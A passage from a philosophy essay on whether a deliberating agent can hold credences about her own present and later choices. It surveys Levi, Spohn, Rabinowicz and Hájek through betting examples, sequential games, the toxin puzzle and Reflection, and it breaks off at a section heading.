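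People sometimes make real bets in this interval. The person in Hájek's example has spent weeks torn between jobs at two universities. Suppose a landlord in one of the cities offers to hold a flat for her if she pays £100 today, which will be wasted if she takes the other job. She can't settle on a job today, but she has to answer the landlord. She would naturally pay if she thought she was 80 per cent likely to go there, and refuse if she thought it was 10 per cent. She is betting on a choice she is still deliberating about, and she doesn't have to forget the bet. Paying gives her a slight extra reason to take that job, but £100 is very little compared with everything else at stake.

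Spohn himself had mentioned small stakes, which may be a simpler remedy than forgetting. With the figures used above, a bet that brings the diner a profit of 1 wouldn't lead her to give up a wine she prefers by 4, so the offer needn't change what she expects to order. Small stakes don't help when her options are almost equally good, because then even a penny might change her choice, and people often deliberate longest about such choices. But she usually can't tell today how closely matched next Tuesday's wines will seem to her. There is only a small chance that a penny would change her order, so a penny bet should measure her credence about Tuesday fairly well.

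### Levi's four options

If the diner decides about the bet and the wine together, it seems wrong to treat them as two separate choices, because she is choosing among combinations of the two. Levi argues for the strong thesis in this way.

Levi's argument relies on the weak thesis, which he words more carefully than Rabinowicz did. He calls a ban on credences of 0 and 1 false as it stands, though for the trivial reason that the diner has credence 1 in a prediction about her own choice, namely that she will order one wine or the other. He also distinguishes having probability 0 from being impossible. If someone tossed a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads would settle at one half with probability 1, but it could still fail to do so. So Levi requires only that each option be a "serious possibility" for the agent, meaning that nothing she is absolutely certain of rules it out.

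Now suppose that the friend offers a bet on the white, the wine that the diner prefers by 4. It pays 10 if she orders the white and nothing if she orders the red. If we count the red as worth 0 and the white as worth 4, her four combinations have these values at a price of 7 and at a price of 10:

| Combination | Bet costs 7 | Bet costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet and order the white | 7 | 4 |
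| Refuse the bet and order the white | 4 | 4 |
| Take the bet and order the red | −7 | −10 |
| Refuse the bet and order the red | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 7, she should take the bet and order the white. At 10, she breaks even if she takes the bet and orders the white. So 10 is the most she would pay for a prize of 10, and her betting rate for ordering the white is 1. The result would be the same if she preferred the white by only a penny.

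If her credence is her betting rate, she must be certain that she will order the white. The weak thesis then implies that the red isn't one of her options. The same would happen to every inferior option in every choice, so the advice to choose the best option would never rule anything out. Levi calls this "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", though not a contradiction, since a person can consistently regard herself as having no choice. To avoid it, he denies that a deliberating agent should have credences about her options that also serve as her betting rates. He says he always meant the argument to assume that credences are betting rates, but admits that he didn't make this explicit in his earlier writings.

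The result also depends on the diner already knowing which wine she prefers. Hájek points out that a person can be certain she will make the best choice and still need time to work out which choice that is. While the diner is comparing the wines, she doesn't know whether to look for a bet on the white or on the red, and she would be rash to pay 10 for either. Her betting rate reaches 1 only when she has finished comparing them, and by then she has little left to deliberate about. Levi might reply that he means an ideally rational agent, who sees immediately which option is best. Hájek answers that such an agent doesn't deliberate at all, and concludes that the slogan should be "rationality crowds out deliberation".

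Another problem arises when two options are equally good. Rabinowicz imagines that the diner likes the wines equally and can bet on the white or on the red, but not both. By Levi's method, she should be willing to pay 10, the full prize, for a bet on the white and order the white, or to pay 10 for a bet on the red and order the red. Her betting rate would then be 1 for each wine, although she will order only one. Levi agrees that this would be absurd, but replies that no rational person would pay the full prize for both bets, and that when two options are equally good, her preferences fix only her betting rate for ordering one or the other, which is 1.

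This doesn't answer the case as Rabinowicz described it, because the diner can't take both bets. Each bet costs her nothing if she combines it with the right wine, which is why the betting rate was 1 when she preferred the white. If the method gives the wrong answer when the wines are equally good, it is hard to see why a one-penny preference should make it a reliable measure of what she believes.

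### Taking the bet on its own

Rabinowicz's main objection is that Levi has shown only that the diner is willing to take the bet *and* order the white. This doesn't show that she is willing to take the bet on its own, which is what Levi needed to measure. At a price of 10 she can't make a profit from the bet, and she will lose 10 if she orders the red. If she has any doubt about what she will order, she should refuse it.

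He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist would prefer to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he is also willing just to swerve. If he isn't sure that he will swerve, he shouldn't accelerate, because accelerating is a good idea only if he also swerves. Likewise, paying 10 for the bet is acceptable only in combination with ordering the white.

In his 2007 reply, Levi says that the doubt doesn't arise in his example. By hypothesis, the diner can choose to take the bet and order the white, and to treat something as an option she must be certain that she will do it if she chooses it. He can make sense of a bet "on its own" only if she isn't deliberating about the wine and regards the order as outside her control. Her only options are then to take the bet or refuse it, and he agrees that she can have a credence about what she will order. But in that situation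 there is no deliberation about the wine to crowd the credence out. He also denies that she has the same betting rate in both situations.

The diner might doubt that she will get the white if she chooses it, perhaps because the waiter is unreliable, and Levi is entitled to exclude that doubt. But she might also doubt that she will choose it, and she can't work out what she will decide from facts about the waiter or her power to carry out her decisions. Levi can insist that she never chooses the bet separately from the wine, so that this second doubt can't affect the price. But then the price would be the same whether she was nearly sure of ordering the white or could hardly make up her mind. Like the gamble on "I accept A", the bet is therefore evidence only of her preferences, not of what she expects to choose.

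Levi more or less accepts this. He writes that if there is a betting rate while she is choosing, it doesn't reveal a degree of belief that she will choose the white. Rabinowicz accepts that a person has no betting rates for her options if she has to decide about the bet and the act together. They disagree about what follows. Levi thinks credences exist to guide choices such as whether to take a bet, so he sees no point in a credence that can't do this. Rabinowicz thinks credences measure how strongly people believe things, and that bets are one way to find this out, though they have known faults.

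Whichever of them is right, the four-option argument doesn't extend to next Tuesday's wine, although the repaired version of Spohn's argument did. Levi needs the diner to be able to choose the bet and the wine together. Unless she can order in advance, she can't choose Tuesday's wine tonight, so no combination lets her stake 10 to win 10 with no chance of losing. She can only take or refuse the bet, and she has to consider how likely she is to order the white on Tuesday. The bet may still give her a motive to order the wine that wins it, but small stakes will usually keep that motive from affecting her choice.

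### Credences without betting rates

Hájek argues that all these arguments go wrong in the step from betting rates to credences. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, because he eventually does every night. But if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less confident, and he imagines himself still awake at five in the morning, panicking. The bet would affect whether he sleeps, just as a bet on the diner's wine affects which wine the diner chooses. But people don't choose to fall asleep in the way they choose a wine, and no one would infer from the example that Hájek has no credence tonight that he will sleep.

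He also finds that Levi elsewhere rejects the link between credences and bets. According to a well-known argument, people should revise their credences in the standard way when they get new evidence. If they don't, a bookmaker can offer them a series of bets over time, each of which they consider fair, that is certain to lose them money overall. Levi replied in 1988 that a sensible person would see the loss coming and refuse some of the bets. But then she refuses bets that are fair by her own credences, so we can't infer her credences from the bets she accepts. This makes it harder for Levi to rest the strong thesis on the assumption that credences are betting rates. It doesn't refute his argument about options, which he offers only on that assumption.

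Rabinowicz tries to preserve some connection with betting by replacing the bet with what he calls a betting commitment. The diner agrees on a price and a prize for a bet that she will order the red, and lets the other party decide whether she will buy the bet or sell it. If she knew she would buy it, she would have a motive to order the red, and if she knew she would sell it, she would have a motive to order the white. Rabinowicz argues that if she has no idea which it will be, she has no new motive either way, so her credence stays the same.

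Rabinowicz supposes that she has no particular probability for buying or selling. If she thought them equally likely, her expected gain from one would cancel her expected loss from the other whatever the price, so she would be indifferent to every commitment and we would learn nothing from her answers. Rabinowicz also supposes that she follows a cautious rule that the philosophers Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed in 1982. Under this rule, a person who can't settle on one set of probabilities should work out each act's expected value under every set she takes seriously, then choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest.

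Suppose her credence that she will order the red is 0.7 and the prize is 10. At a price of 7, buying the bet is worth 0.7 × 10 − 7 = 0, and selling it is also worth 0, so she can accept the commitment. At a price of 6, buying is worth 1 but selling is worth −1, so the lowest value is −1 and she refuses. At 8, buying is worth −1, so she refuses again. In general, with credence P, prize S and price C, buying is worth P × S − C and selling is worth C − P × S. Both avoid a loss only when C/S equals P, so the one price she will accept reveals her credence, even though she is still choosing.

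The proof depends heavily on the cautious rule. Rabinowicz notes that under Levi's own rule, she should refuse the bet even at a price of 7. When the expected values are equal, she must compare the worst outcomes under that rule, and she could lose 7 by buying the bet and then ordering the white.

The cautious rule also causes trouble if she applies it to the wine. Suppose she has accepted the commitment at 7, and still doesn't know whether she will be buying or selling when the waiter arrives. If she orders the red, the most she can lose is 3, because she may have to sell the bet for 7 and pay out 10. If she orders the white, she can lose 7, because she may have to buy the bet at that price and win nothing. A cautious person would therefore lean towards the red, so the commitment gives her a new motive after all. The two possible losses are equal only when the price is half the prize. With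 very small stakes the lean would be slight, but then an ordinary bet might work nearly as well.

Rabinowicz doesn't recommend commitments as a practical method, because people hardly ever know so little about whether they will be buying or selling. If the diner had even the slightest hint that she would be buying, she would have a reason to order the red. His point is that she can have a credence even if nobody could find out what it is. Joyce took the same view in 2002, writing that the trouble with bets shows only that credences about one's acts are hard to measure.

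A defender of the strong thesis can still appeal to Ramsey's definition of a credence as a betting rate. On that definition, the diner has no credence about tonight's wine when she chooses the wine and the bet together, but she can have one about Tuesday's, as long as the bets that measure it are too small to affect her order or she forgets them. If credences aren't betting rates, the bets give no reason to deny her a credence about either evening. They are just a much better guide to her expectations about Tuesday than about tonight.

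## Which later choices can be given a probability while one deliberates now?

Small bets can measure the diner's credence about next Tuesday's wine, and most defenders of the crowding-out thesis allow her to have one. But these defenders can't exempt every later choice, because if what she does next week depends on what she is deciding now, the strong thesis also rules out a credence about what she will do next week.

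### What Levi, Spohn and Schick allow

Levi set out his view in *Consequentialism and sequential choice* (1991), which is about decisions made in stages. At stage 1 the agent chooses between A and B. At stage 2 she will choose between 1 and 2 if she picked A, or between 3 and 4 if she picked B. In a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Levi lets her have credences at stage 1 about what she will choose at stage 2 after either pick. She can't do any of the stage-2 acts yet, so they aren't yet her options, and she can predict them as she would predict someone else's choices.

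Levi later restated the point using terms from the statistician Leonard Savage, who assigned probabilities to states of the world but not to acts. Levi added that the same proposition can be an act in one decision and a state in another. On Sunday, when the diner is choosing a restaurant for Tuesday, "I order the white on Tuesday" is a state, and she can say how likely it is. By Tuesday evening, when she is choosing the wine, it has become an act and no longer gets a probability.

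Spohn's view is less clear. In *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie* (Spohn, 1978), his rule against assigning probabilities to acts covers any act still open to the decision maker, but not other people's acts or her own past ones. Ledwig, in *The Rationality of Probabilities for Actions in Decision Theory*, takes the rule to cover her future actions. Yet in the same passage of *Grundlagen*, Spohn concedes that people often have beliefs about what they will do. If a visitor found him pondering his next move in a game of correspondence chess, he might say that he would probably castle. If the visitor kept asking whether he really believed that, Spohn would answer crossly that the question was whether he wanted to. He admits that he still has to reconcile such remarks with his rule, and leaves this to a later chapter.

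Rabinowicz reports that Spohn had changed his mind by 1999. But in his paper from that year, *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn writes that he "granted from the beginning" that people can have beliefs about later behaviour they aren't deliberating about. The word "future" may have caused some of the confusion. Any act a person is deliberating about is in the future, so a ban on probabilities for "future actions" could apply to those acts alone or to everything she will ever do.

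Still, in 1977 Spohn denied that the low probability of his wearing shorts next winter was really a probability for an act. By 1999 he accepted probabilities for later acts, provided that the agent derives them by estimating how likely she is to get into various situations and working out what it would be best to do in each. Suppose the diner knows that on Tuesday the red will be best if the restaurant has steak and the white will be best if it has only fish. If she is 70 per cent sure of the steak, her credence that she will order the red is 0.7. This method gives her no probability for the act she is choosing now.

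This method assumes that she will always do what is best. Ledwig found a related weakness in the 1977 version by considering the remark "It is unlikely that I will run 100 metres in 9 seconds next year". If Spohn is right, the speaker means that she is unlikely to get into a situation where running that fast would be best. But in an Olympic final it would certainly be best, and she still couldn't do it. Spohn could reply that nobody can run 100 metres in 9 seconds at will, so only trying to do it is an act. That reply answers the sprint example, but not the case of a man who is sure that he could get up for a run on Saturday, and that it would be best, but doubts that he will. Spohn's method can't represent this doubt about himself.

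Schick extended the weak thesis furthest, to choices that a person merely expects to face, because she can already agonize over them. But people can agonize over nearly any choice they see coming. If the diner spends Sunday evening agonizing over Tuesday's wine, she is deliberating about it, and the weak thesis already applies. If she doesn't, it's hard to see why merely being able to agonize should stop her from being certain that she will have the white.

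### A game that needs a self-prediction

Rabinowicz thinks that a ban on predicting later choices would seriously damage game theory and the theory of sequential choice, where an early decision determines which decisions the same agent faces later. His example is a game in which two players always receive the same amount. The first player can stop at once, which gives each player 9, or continue. The second player can then end the game with nothing for either of them, or let the first player make a last choice between 10 each and nothing.

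Game theorists usually solve such games by backward induction, starting with the last move and working back to the first. At the last move, 10 is better than nothing, so the first player will take it. The second player can foresee this, so he will go on. The first player can foresee both choices, so he will go on too. His reasoning at the first move therefore relies on a prediction about his own choice at the last.

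Suppose he is sure that the second player will go on, which is reasonable, since the second player gains nothing by stopping. Let p be the first player's credence that he will take the 10 if the game gets that far. Going on is then worth 10 × p to him, so it beats the safe 9 only if p is more than 0.9. He may doubt himself because he knows that he gets muddled under pressure, or because he suspects that by then he will be annoyed enough with his partner to want them both to get nothing. (Spohn could accommodate the second doubt, as a doubt about which situation the player will be in.)

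If the strong thesis covered later choices, it would leave the player without a value for p. Rabinowicz brings up the game against Schick in particular, but Schick's own restriction does less harm than this suggests, because it rules out only certainty. The textbook argument for going on assumes that the player is certain of his last move, but he can make the right decision without being certain. A credence of 0.99 would be enough to make going on worthwhile even if the last prize were only 9.10 instead of 10.

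### Why a plan is not an option

The first player might try to avoid predicting himself by choosing his whole course at once, deciding now to go on and then take the 10. Game theorists describe a game in extensive form when they set out the moves one by one, and in normal form when they list complete plans and treat each as a single option. In normal form, the first player compares three plans: stop, go on and take the 10, or go on and take nothing. If he is sure of his partner, the second plan is worth 10, and he doesn't have to ask how likely he is to carry it out.

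Levi says it follows from the crowding-out thesis that the two forms are not equivalent. His reasoning seems to be that if the plan were an option at the first move, taking the 10 would be part of what the player is then choosing, so he couldn't have a credence that he will take it. But according to Levi, he can have one at that point, so the plan can't be an option for him.

Levi's rule that an agent must be certain of carrying out an option if she chooses it leads to the same conclusion. A player who is 95 per cent sure that he would take the 10 doesn't meet this requirement for the whole plan, so the most he can choose at the first move is to go on.

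The difference also matters in Levi's two-stage tree. Suppose the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 are worth 10, 0, 8 and 7 respectively. If plans were options, the agent should choose A followed by 1, which is worth 10. But if she thinks she would have only a 0.6 chance of choosing 1 after picking A, then A has an expected value of 6. B is worth at least 7 whatever she does afterwards, so she should pick B.

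Levi had another reason to resist treating plans as options. The economist Peter Hammond had argued from the equivalence of the two forms that a rational person must be able to rank all her options. Levi thinks that people with conflicting values or unsettled probabilities can be rational without such a ranking. Rejecting the equivalence lets him reject Hammond's argument. This gives him a motive for holding the crowding-out thesis, but not evidence for it.

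A person can doubt that she will carry out a plan without suspecting herself of weakness or fickleness. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers ideally rational agents whose basic desires are stable and who learn nothing relevant between one choice and the next. He describes a case in which, under some forms of causal decision theory, such an agent can rationally choose a plan but can't rationally carry it out. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about. If one of those forms is right, even an ideal agent can't always assume she will carry out a good plan.

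### When a later choice depends on a present one

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to hire a running trainer. She thinks the chance that she will run a marathon next year is 0.6 if she hires him and 0.2 if she doesn't. Running the marathon is a later choice, because she doesn't have to decide about it until spring. It might seem that she can now have an ordinary credence, perhaps 0.5, that she will run it.

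Let A be her hiring the trainer and E her running the marathon. By the laws of probability, her overall credence in E has to be an average of the two conditional credences, weighted by how likely she is to hire him:

P(E) = P(A) × P(E|A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(E|not-A)

We can rearrange this to find P(A):

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E|not-A)] / [P(E|A) − P(E|not-A)]

With her figures, P(A) is (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2), or 0.75. Saying that she is 50 per cent likely to run the marathon therefore commits her to a 75 per cent probability of hiring the trainer. Saying 30 per cent would commit her to 25 per cent. She can't consistently say 70 per cent, because she would have only a 60 per cent chance of running even if she were certain to hire him.

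Spohn stated this result in 1977 as an immediate consequence of his rule. A model that leaves out the probabilities of acts must also leave out the unconditional probability of any event that depends on them. Rabinowicz notes that this applies to the agent's own later acts too. So under the strong thesis, while the woman is choosing whether to hire the trainer, she can have the two conditional credences, 0.6 and 0.2, but no unconditional credence that she will run.

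She might instead say that her chance of running is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. This is harmless, because it implies nothing about whether she will hire the trainer. But she can't narrow the range. If she said "between 0.4 and 0.6", for example, it would follow that she was at least 50 per cent likely to hire him. Levi's version of the strong thesis is stricter, and doesn't allow her even an indeterminate credence about her options, one that lies somewhere between 0 and 1. He would presumably regard the range as a fact about her two conditional credences, and not as a third opinion.

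The strong thesis officially concerns only unconditional credences, but it also limits conditional ones. Rabinowicz shows that an agent can calculate how likely she is to perform her acts if she has credences both about the consequences given the acts and about the acts given the consequences. Suppose the woman thinks, "If I run the marathon, there's a 90 per cent chance that I'll have hired the trainer." This and her other two figures again imply that she is 75 per cent likely to hire him. So she can reason from hiring to running, but has to be careful about reasoning in the other direction.

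She can still make a good decision about the trainer because, as with the diner's two wines, her conditional credences are enough to work out which option is better.

The same goes for Rabinowicz's game. The first player can't take the 10 if he stops at once, so an overall credence that he will take it would reveal how likely he thinks he is to go on. But he needs only p, his credence that he will take the 10 *if* the game gets that far. Levi's remark about stage 2 was also conditional, so Levi can apply the strong thesis to everything that depends on a present option and still let people plan ahead.

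A range may not be enough when another decision depends on the later choice. Suppose that the woman has to book a hotel near the finish line today, and that the booking is worth the money only if she is more than 40 per cent likely to run. She can't decide using her range of 0.2 to 0.6, though she could if the threshold were 10 or 70 per cent. She could decide about the trainer first, or decide about him and the hotel together. But if she won't meet him until next week, she may not be ready to do either. She is then like the person who had to answer a landlord before she had chosen between two universities. An estimate of how likely she is to hire the trainer would help, but according to the strong thesis she can't make one while she is deliberating about whether to hire him.

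### Choices that go together

The formula applies whenever E is more likely given A than given not-A, even if A does nothing to cause E. Hájek uses this to argue that the strong thesis affects many more credences than its defenders had in mind.

A man is choosing between pizza and Chinese food for dinner on a Tuesday, when his local pub sells two pizzas for the price of one. He believes that he will make the same choice next Tuesday, because he will have the same reasons then. Pizza next week is certain given pizza tonight and impossible given Chinese tonight, so any credence he has that he will eat pizza next week must equal his credence that he will eat it tonight. According to the strong thesis, he can have neither credence while he deliberates. If instead pizza next week had a probability of 0.8 given pizza tonight and 0.4 given Chinese, he could only place its probability between 0.4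 and 0.8.

Hájek tells a similar story in which his twin faces the same decision and, he believes, will choose as he does. In that case he can't have a credence about the twin's choice either. So Levi can still treat a person's own later choices like other people's, since both lose their probabilities if she thinks they are correlated with what she is choosing now. Hájek admits that defenders of the thesis can accept such results, but he wants them to see how far the gaps in a person's credences extend.

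In a note, Rabinowicz discusses a harder case, the absent-minded driver, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein invented. A man driving home at night has to leave the motorway at the second of two exits. The exits look alike, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. To decide whether to turn off, he needs some idea of which exit he is at, and this depends on how he behaves at exits. If he always turns off, he must be at the first, whereas if he always drives on, he could just as well be at the second. He also needs to know what he would do at the next exit, if there is one.

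But the driver has the same beliefs and desires at both exits and makes up his mind in the same way. So any estimate of what he does at the other exit is also an estimate of what he will do at this one, which the strong thesis rules out. Conditional credences alone are not enough here, because he needs the estimate to choose. He might have settled on a policy before he set out, such as tossing a coin at every exit. But that would treat a plan as an option, which Levi allows only if the driver is certain that he would carry it out.

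Few people are in the driver's position, but weaker correlations between present and later choices are very common. Almost any choice gives a person a little evidence about herself, and so about what she will do later. Skipping the gym tonight, for example, is some evidence that she will skip it next month. If the strong thesis rules out assigning one credence to a later act whenever that act is correlated, even slightly, with a present option, it may leave her with very few credences about her later acts.

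In practice the loss is often tiny, because her remaining range is only as wide as the difference her present choice makes. Suppose a man has had pizza on 40 of the last 50 Tuesdays. Laplace's rule for estimating a chance from a record is to divide the number of successes plus one by the number of trials plus two. If the man has pizza tonight, the rule gives a chance of 42/53, or about 0.79, that he will have it next Tuesday. If he has something else, the chance is 41/53, or about 0.77. Under the strong thesis, he may not be allowed to settle on 0.78 while he is deciding what to have tonight, but the range is too narrow to affect his plans for next week.

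With no record, the same rule gives him a chance of two-thirds if he has pizza tonight and one-third if he doesn't. That range is so wide that it hardly counts as a forecast. People are in a similar position when they do something for the first time, such as answering work emails at the weekend in a new job or lending money to a brother. They may reasonably suspect that they will go on as they begin. So the strong thesis most undermines forecasts of habits that are only starting to form.

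A long record helps only if the man's choices vary from week to week for unrelated reasons, such as his mood or the weather. If he believes, like Hájek, that the same reasons will determine his choice on both Tuesdays, he can infer next week's choice from tonight's alone, however often he has had pizza before.

Rabinowicz points out that some of a person's later choices may not depend on anything she can do now. When P(E|A) and P(E|not-A) are equal, the formula has a zero denominator and gives no probability for A, so she can have any credence in E. He adds that she isn't always facing a choice. While she is waiting for a bus and has nothing to decide, the strong thesis doesn't rule out any of her forecasts.

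### Settling a later act today

When the diner orders Tuesday's wine by telephone, she is choosing now, and on Tuesday she has nothing left to decide. But some other ways of settling what one will do still leave a choice to make later.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, imagines being unable to keep up a habit of morning walks. For a small fee, some neuroscientists promise to make sure that she will decide to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning, and she is confident that they can do it. In her view, paying them arranges for her later decisions without yet making them. Shortly before 7:30 she may notice the dreary weather and her warm coffee and decide to stay on the couch, while remaining confident that the scientists will somehow change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks, "eh, fine, I'll go for a walk," and only then does she decide to go.

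Paying the fee was a present choice, and the walk was a later choice that depended on it. Suppose her chance of walking tomorrow is 0.3 if she doesn't pay and 0.99 if she does. While she is deciding whether to pay, under the strong thesis, she can have both figures but no single credence that she will walk. Once she has paid, paying is no longer one of her options, so she can be 99 per cent sure that she will walk. This change comes only from her decision about the fee, since she hasn't learned anything new about the scientists or her own laziness.

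Most people have to rely on their own resolve instead. Hieronymi observes that a person's confidence that her resolve will hold can be a crucial part of her reason for becoming a whistle-blower or adopting a child. She imagines an opponent replying that such a person isn't yet certain what she will do later, only that she will see it through *if* she sets out. Hieronymi thinks this concedes too little, because a person can be certain of a decision she hasn't yet made. But the whistle-blower needs only the conditional certainty to make her decision, and the strong thesis allows it.

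The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), which Spohn discusses, makes it harder to say what a person can settle in advance. Someone will receive a large reward if at midnight she firmly intends to drink a toxin the next day, whether or not she then drinks it. The toxin would make her painfully sick for several hours but do no lasting harm. She knows at midnight that she will have no reason to drink it the next day, so it isn't clear that she can form the intention. If drinking is a present choice at midnight, the strong thesis implies that she can't have a credence about it. If it is a later choice, she can estimate how likely she is to drink, and the estimate will probably be low.

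Spohn observes that a theorist can describe the situation either way, because decision theory has no rule for how long a single act lasts. One can divide the time between midnight and the drink into several choices, or treat it all as one act, so that drinking the toxin is part of what she does at midnight. He calls this merging a "formal trick" and concedes that it may seem illegitimate, since one has to look at the separate choices first to see which ones would be advantageous to merge. The trick would also make the ban on option-credences rather arbitrary, because whether she could have a credence that she will drink would depend on how somebody had chosen to divide the time into acts.

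Levi's requirement that an agent be certain of doing what she chooses gives a less arbitrary answer. If at midnight she could start a machine that was sure to make her swallow the toxin, she could choose then to drink it. If she can only form an intention at midnight, she will have to choose again the next day, so drinking is a later choice.

But this requirement is strict. The restaurant might lose the diner's telephone order, so all she can choose in the morning is to place it. Similarly, much of what people call deciding about next month is deciding what to do today with next month in mind, such as signing a contract or buying a ticket. The woman who wants to run every morning for a year can only make a resolution today and put her shoes by the door. Under the strong thesis, she can have one credence that she will still be running in March if she makes the resolution, and another if she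 doesn't. But she can't say how likely she is to be running in March until she has decided whether to make the resolution.

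## What happens to a forecast of one's choice when the time to choose arrives?

Most defenders of the crowding-out thesis apply it only to present choices, but every later choice that a person faces becomes a present one. In the morning, the diner may have a credence of 1/2 that she will order the red tonight and 1/2 that she will order the white. At 7 pm the waiter brings the wine list and she starts to deliberate. According to the strong thesis, she now has no credence about whether she will order the red. Ten minutes later she settles on the white, and she again has a credence that she will order the red, now close to zero. Hájek and Rabinowicz both object that nothing happened at 7 pm to justify losing the earlier credence. She still has the evidence she had in the morning, and she may well remember how she arrived at her estimate.

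A ban that also covered later choices would avoid this problem, because in the morning she would have had no credence to lose. But it would stop her from planning around what she expects to do.

### Conditionalisation and Reflection

Conditionalisation is the standard rule for revising credences in response to evidence. If E is everything a person has just learned, her new credence in any proposition X should equal her old credence in X given E:

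P_new(X) = P_old(X|E)

For example, suppose she thought last night that rain was 80 per cent likely given black clouds in the morning. If she now sees black clouds and learns nothing else, she should be 80 per cent sure of rain.

Let R be the proposition that the diner orders the red, and let E be everything she learns when she sits down at seven, such as the time and the look of the wine list. Suppose she expected all of it and it favours neither wine. Then her morning credence in R given E was 1/2, so by conditionalisation her credence in R should still be 1/2. Conditionalisation replaces one credence with another and can't leave her without one. Hájek adds that losing the credence violates even the weaker principle that people should revise their credences only in response to evidence.

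He makes the same complaint about the credence's return at ten past seven. Let D be the proposition that she has decided on the white. Her new credence in R should be her old credence in R given D, which is about 0. On the textbook definition she had no such conditional credence, because she had no credence in D while she was deliberating. But if conditional credence is basic, she could have been sure all along that she wouldn't order the red if she decided on the white, and only the loss at seven remains to be explained.

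The loss also conflicts with the Reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. According to Reflection, a person's credence in X now should equal the credence she expects, on average, to have in X at any later time. If she thinks tomorrow's weather forecast is equally likely to leave her 90 per cent or 30 per cent sure of rain, she should be 60 per cent sure now. In the morning the diner knows that she will be deliberating at seven. If she accepts the strong thesis, she expects to have no credence in R then, so there is nothing to average. By Reflection she should have no credence in R now, but she has a credence of 1/2.

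Reflection causes no trouble if she looks ahead to eight o'clock. By then she will be certain of one wine or the other, and she now thinks each is equally likely, so the average for either wine is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.5. The conflict arises only for the minutes she spends deliberating, and Liu and Price deny that Reflection should apply to such times. Suppose Miss Marple knows before lunch that she will find new evidence at lunch and spend the afternoon working out what it means. Taken literally, Reflection would require her to suspend her opinion of the butler before lunch. Liu and Price's answer seems good enough, since Reflection needs exceptions anyway. For example, a man who expects to be drunk at midnight, and certain by then that he is fit to drive, shouldn't be certain of it now.

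It is harder to explain why a person's credence about a choice should vanish when she learns that the choice is hers. Hájek describes someone who knows a great deal about an agent's options, values and habits, has credences about what the agent will choose, and then discovers that she is the agent. For instance, a woman wondering whether to emigrate might read an anonymous case file about someone facing the same decision and conclude that this person is 70 per cent likely to go. If she then recognises the file as her own, the strong thesis requires her to drop the estimate. Hájek adds that if she is only slightly unsure whose file it is, she can be certain of complying with the thesis only by having no credence about the choice at all.

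Liu and Price reply that she has learned more than a name, because she can now find out what this person will do by making up her mind. They hold that this way of finding out replaces the other. But this reply repeats their argument from transparency, so it will persuade only people who already accept that argument.

### Giving the credence up

Levi would say that the diner has to "contract" her credence at seven, which means giving it up so that she can choose. It can be reasonable to set an opinion aside for a purpose, as when a scientist stops relying on a theory she accepts in order to give its rival a fair hearing. But Rabinowicz asks what purpose the diner has. Starting to deliberate doesn't undermine the evidence for her estimate, so she has a reason to give it up only if keeping it would do some harm.

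Hájek thinks that Levi in particular needs an answer, because Levi was a pragmatist about belief. He held that people should justify a change in their views as they justify an action, by showing that it is the best available, or at least acceptable, given the aims of their inquiry. On Levi's account the diner changes her view twice in ten minutes, and Hájek doubts that Levi could justify either change this way. Levi might reply that if she kept the credence and bet accordingly, the inferior wine would no longer be an option. That reply depends on his four-option argument, which seems to measure only her preferences. In any case, by 2007 Levi allowed a deliberating agent to have such credences as long as she doesn't use them to evaluate her options, so it is unclear why the diner would need to give anything up.

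Liu and Price defend the gap. They compare the diner to a satnav that shows no route while it recalculates, and to an old-fashioned airport arrivals board whose flaps are still spinning. They call such an interruption a "benign updating gap". Any system that takes time to update will have one, including a person who follows conditionalisation but needs an afternoon to do the calculations. They say a formal theory of belief is at fault if it does not allow for these gaps.

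However, the satnav recalculates because the car has missed a turning, and Marple goes out to think because she has found new evidence, whereas the diner has found nothing new at seven. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and use transparency to explain it. The comparison also gives their view less support than it needs. A driver who reaches a junction before the satnav has finished recalculating would do better to follow the old route than to guess. Similarly, if somebody needs to know at five past seven which wine the diner will order, her morning estimate is still useful, and she can consult it as easily as anyone else. Liu and Price allow that a model of Marple could keep her old 75 per cent, marked as under review.

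### Keeping the credence out of the choice

Another answer is that the diner still has her credence at seven but doesn't use it to choose. In a variant that Rabinowicz considers on behalf of the thesis's defenders, one module of the mind estimates probabilities and another chooses. The choosing module receives some of the estimates, such as how likely each wine is to cause a headache, but not the estimate that she will order the red. The defenders then don't have to explain how she would lose her credence.

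Sobel doubted that anything so elaborate happens, but he agreed that the credence remains. He thought nobody would say, "except for the sake of maintaining an argument", that a deliberating person's opinion had formed only when someone asked for it.

The separation would have to be extensive. Suppose the diner's morning credence in the red was two-thirds. With headache probabilities of 0.3 for the red and 0.1 for the white, her overall credence in a headache was 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.1, or about 0.23. If the choosing module received that figure along with the two headache probabilities, it could calculate the two-thirds. So the estimating module would also have to withhold her overall credence in a headache, and in everything else that depends on the wine. Yet she may need that credence for another choice, such as whether to ask a friend to bring aspirin.

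According to Hájek, Price suggested something similar in a 2015 talk. Price said that a deliberating agent may have credences about what she will choose, but that they are "muted", meaning that they don't guide her decision as credences usually do. The philosopher John Cusbert compared this to a clutch, which lets an engine run without turning the wheels. Price describes only what the credences don't do, so his version doesn't depend on any theory about the parts of the mind.

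Hájek welcomes this as a retreat, because a muted credence is still a credence. He also asks what makes it a credence. According to functionalism, a mental state is the state it is because of what it does, so a state that did none of the things credences do would not be a credence. But the diner's muted credence can still determine what she answers when someone asks what she'll probably have, and how surprised she is by her own decision. Someone who follows Ramsey more strictly, and takes a credence to be a readiness to act, will find it harder to say what is left of a credence that no longer influences action.

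Both versions solve the problem of the vanishing credence by conceding that the credence remains. They keep only the claim that she shouldn't use it in choosing, which is close to Levi's 2007 position.

### Revising the credence while deliberating

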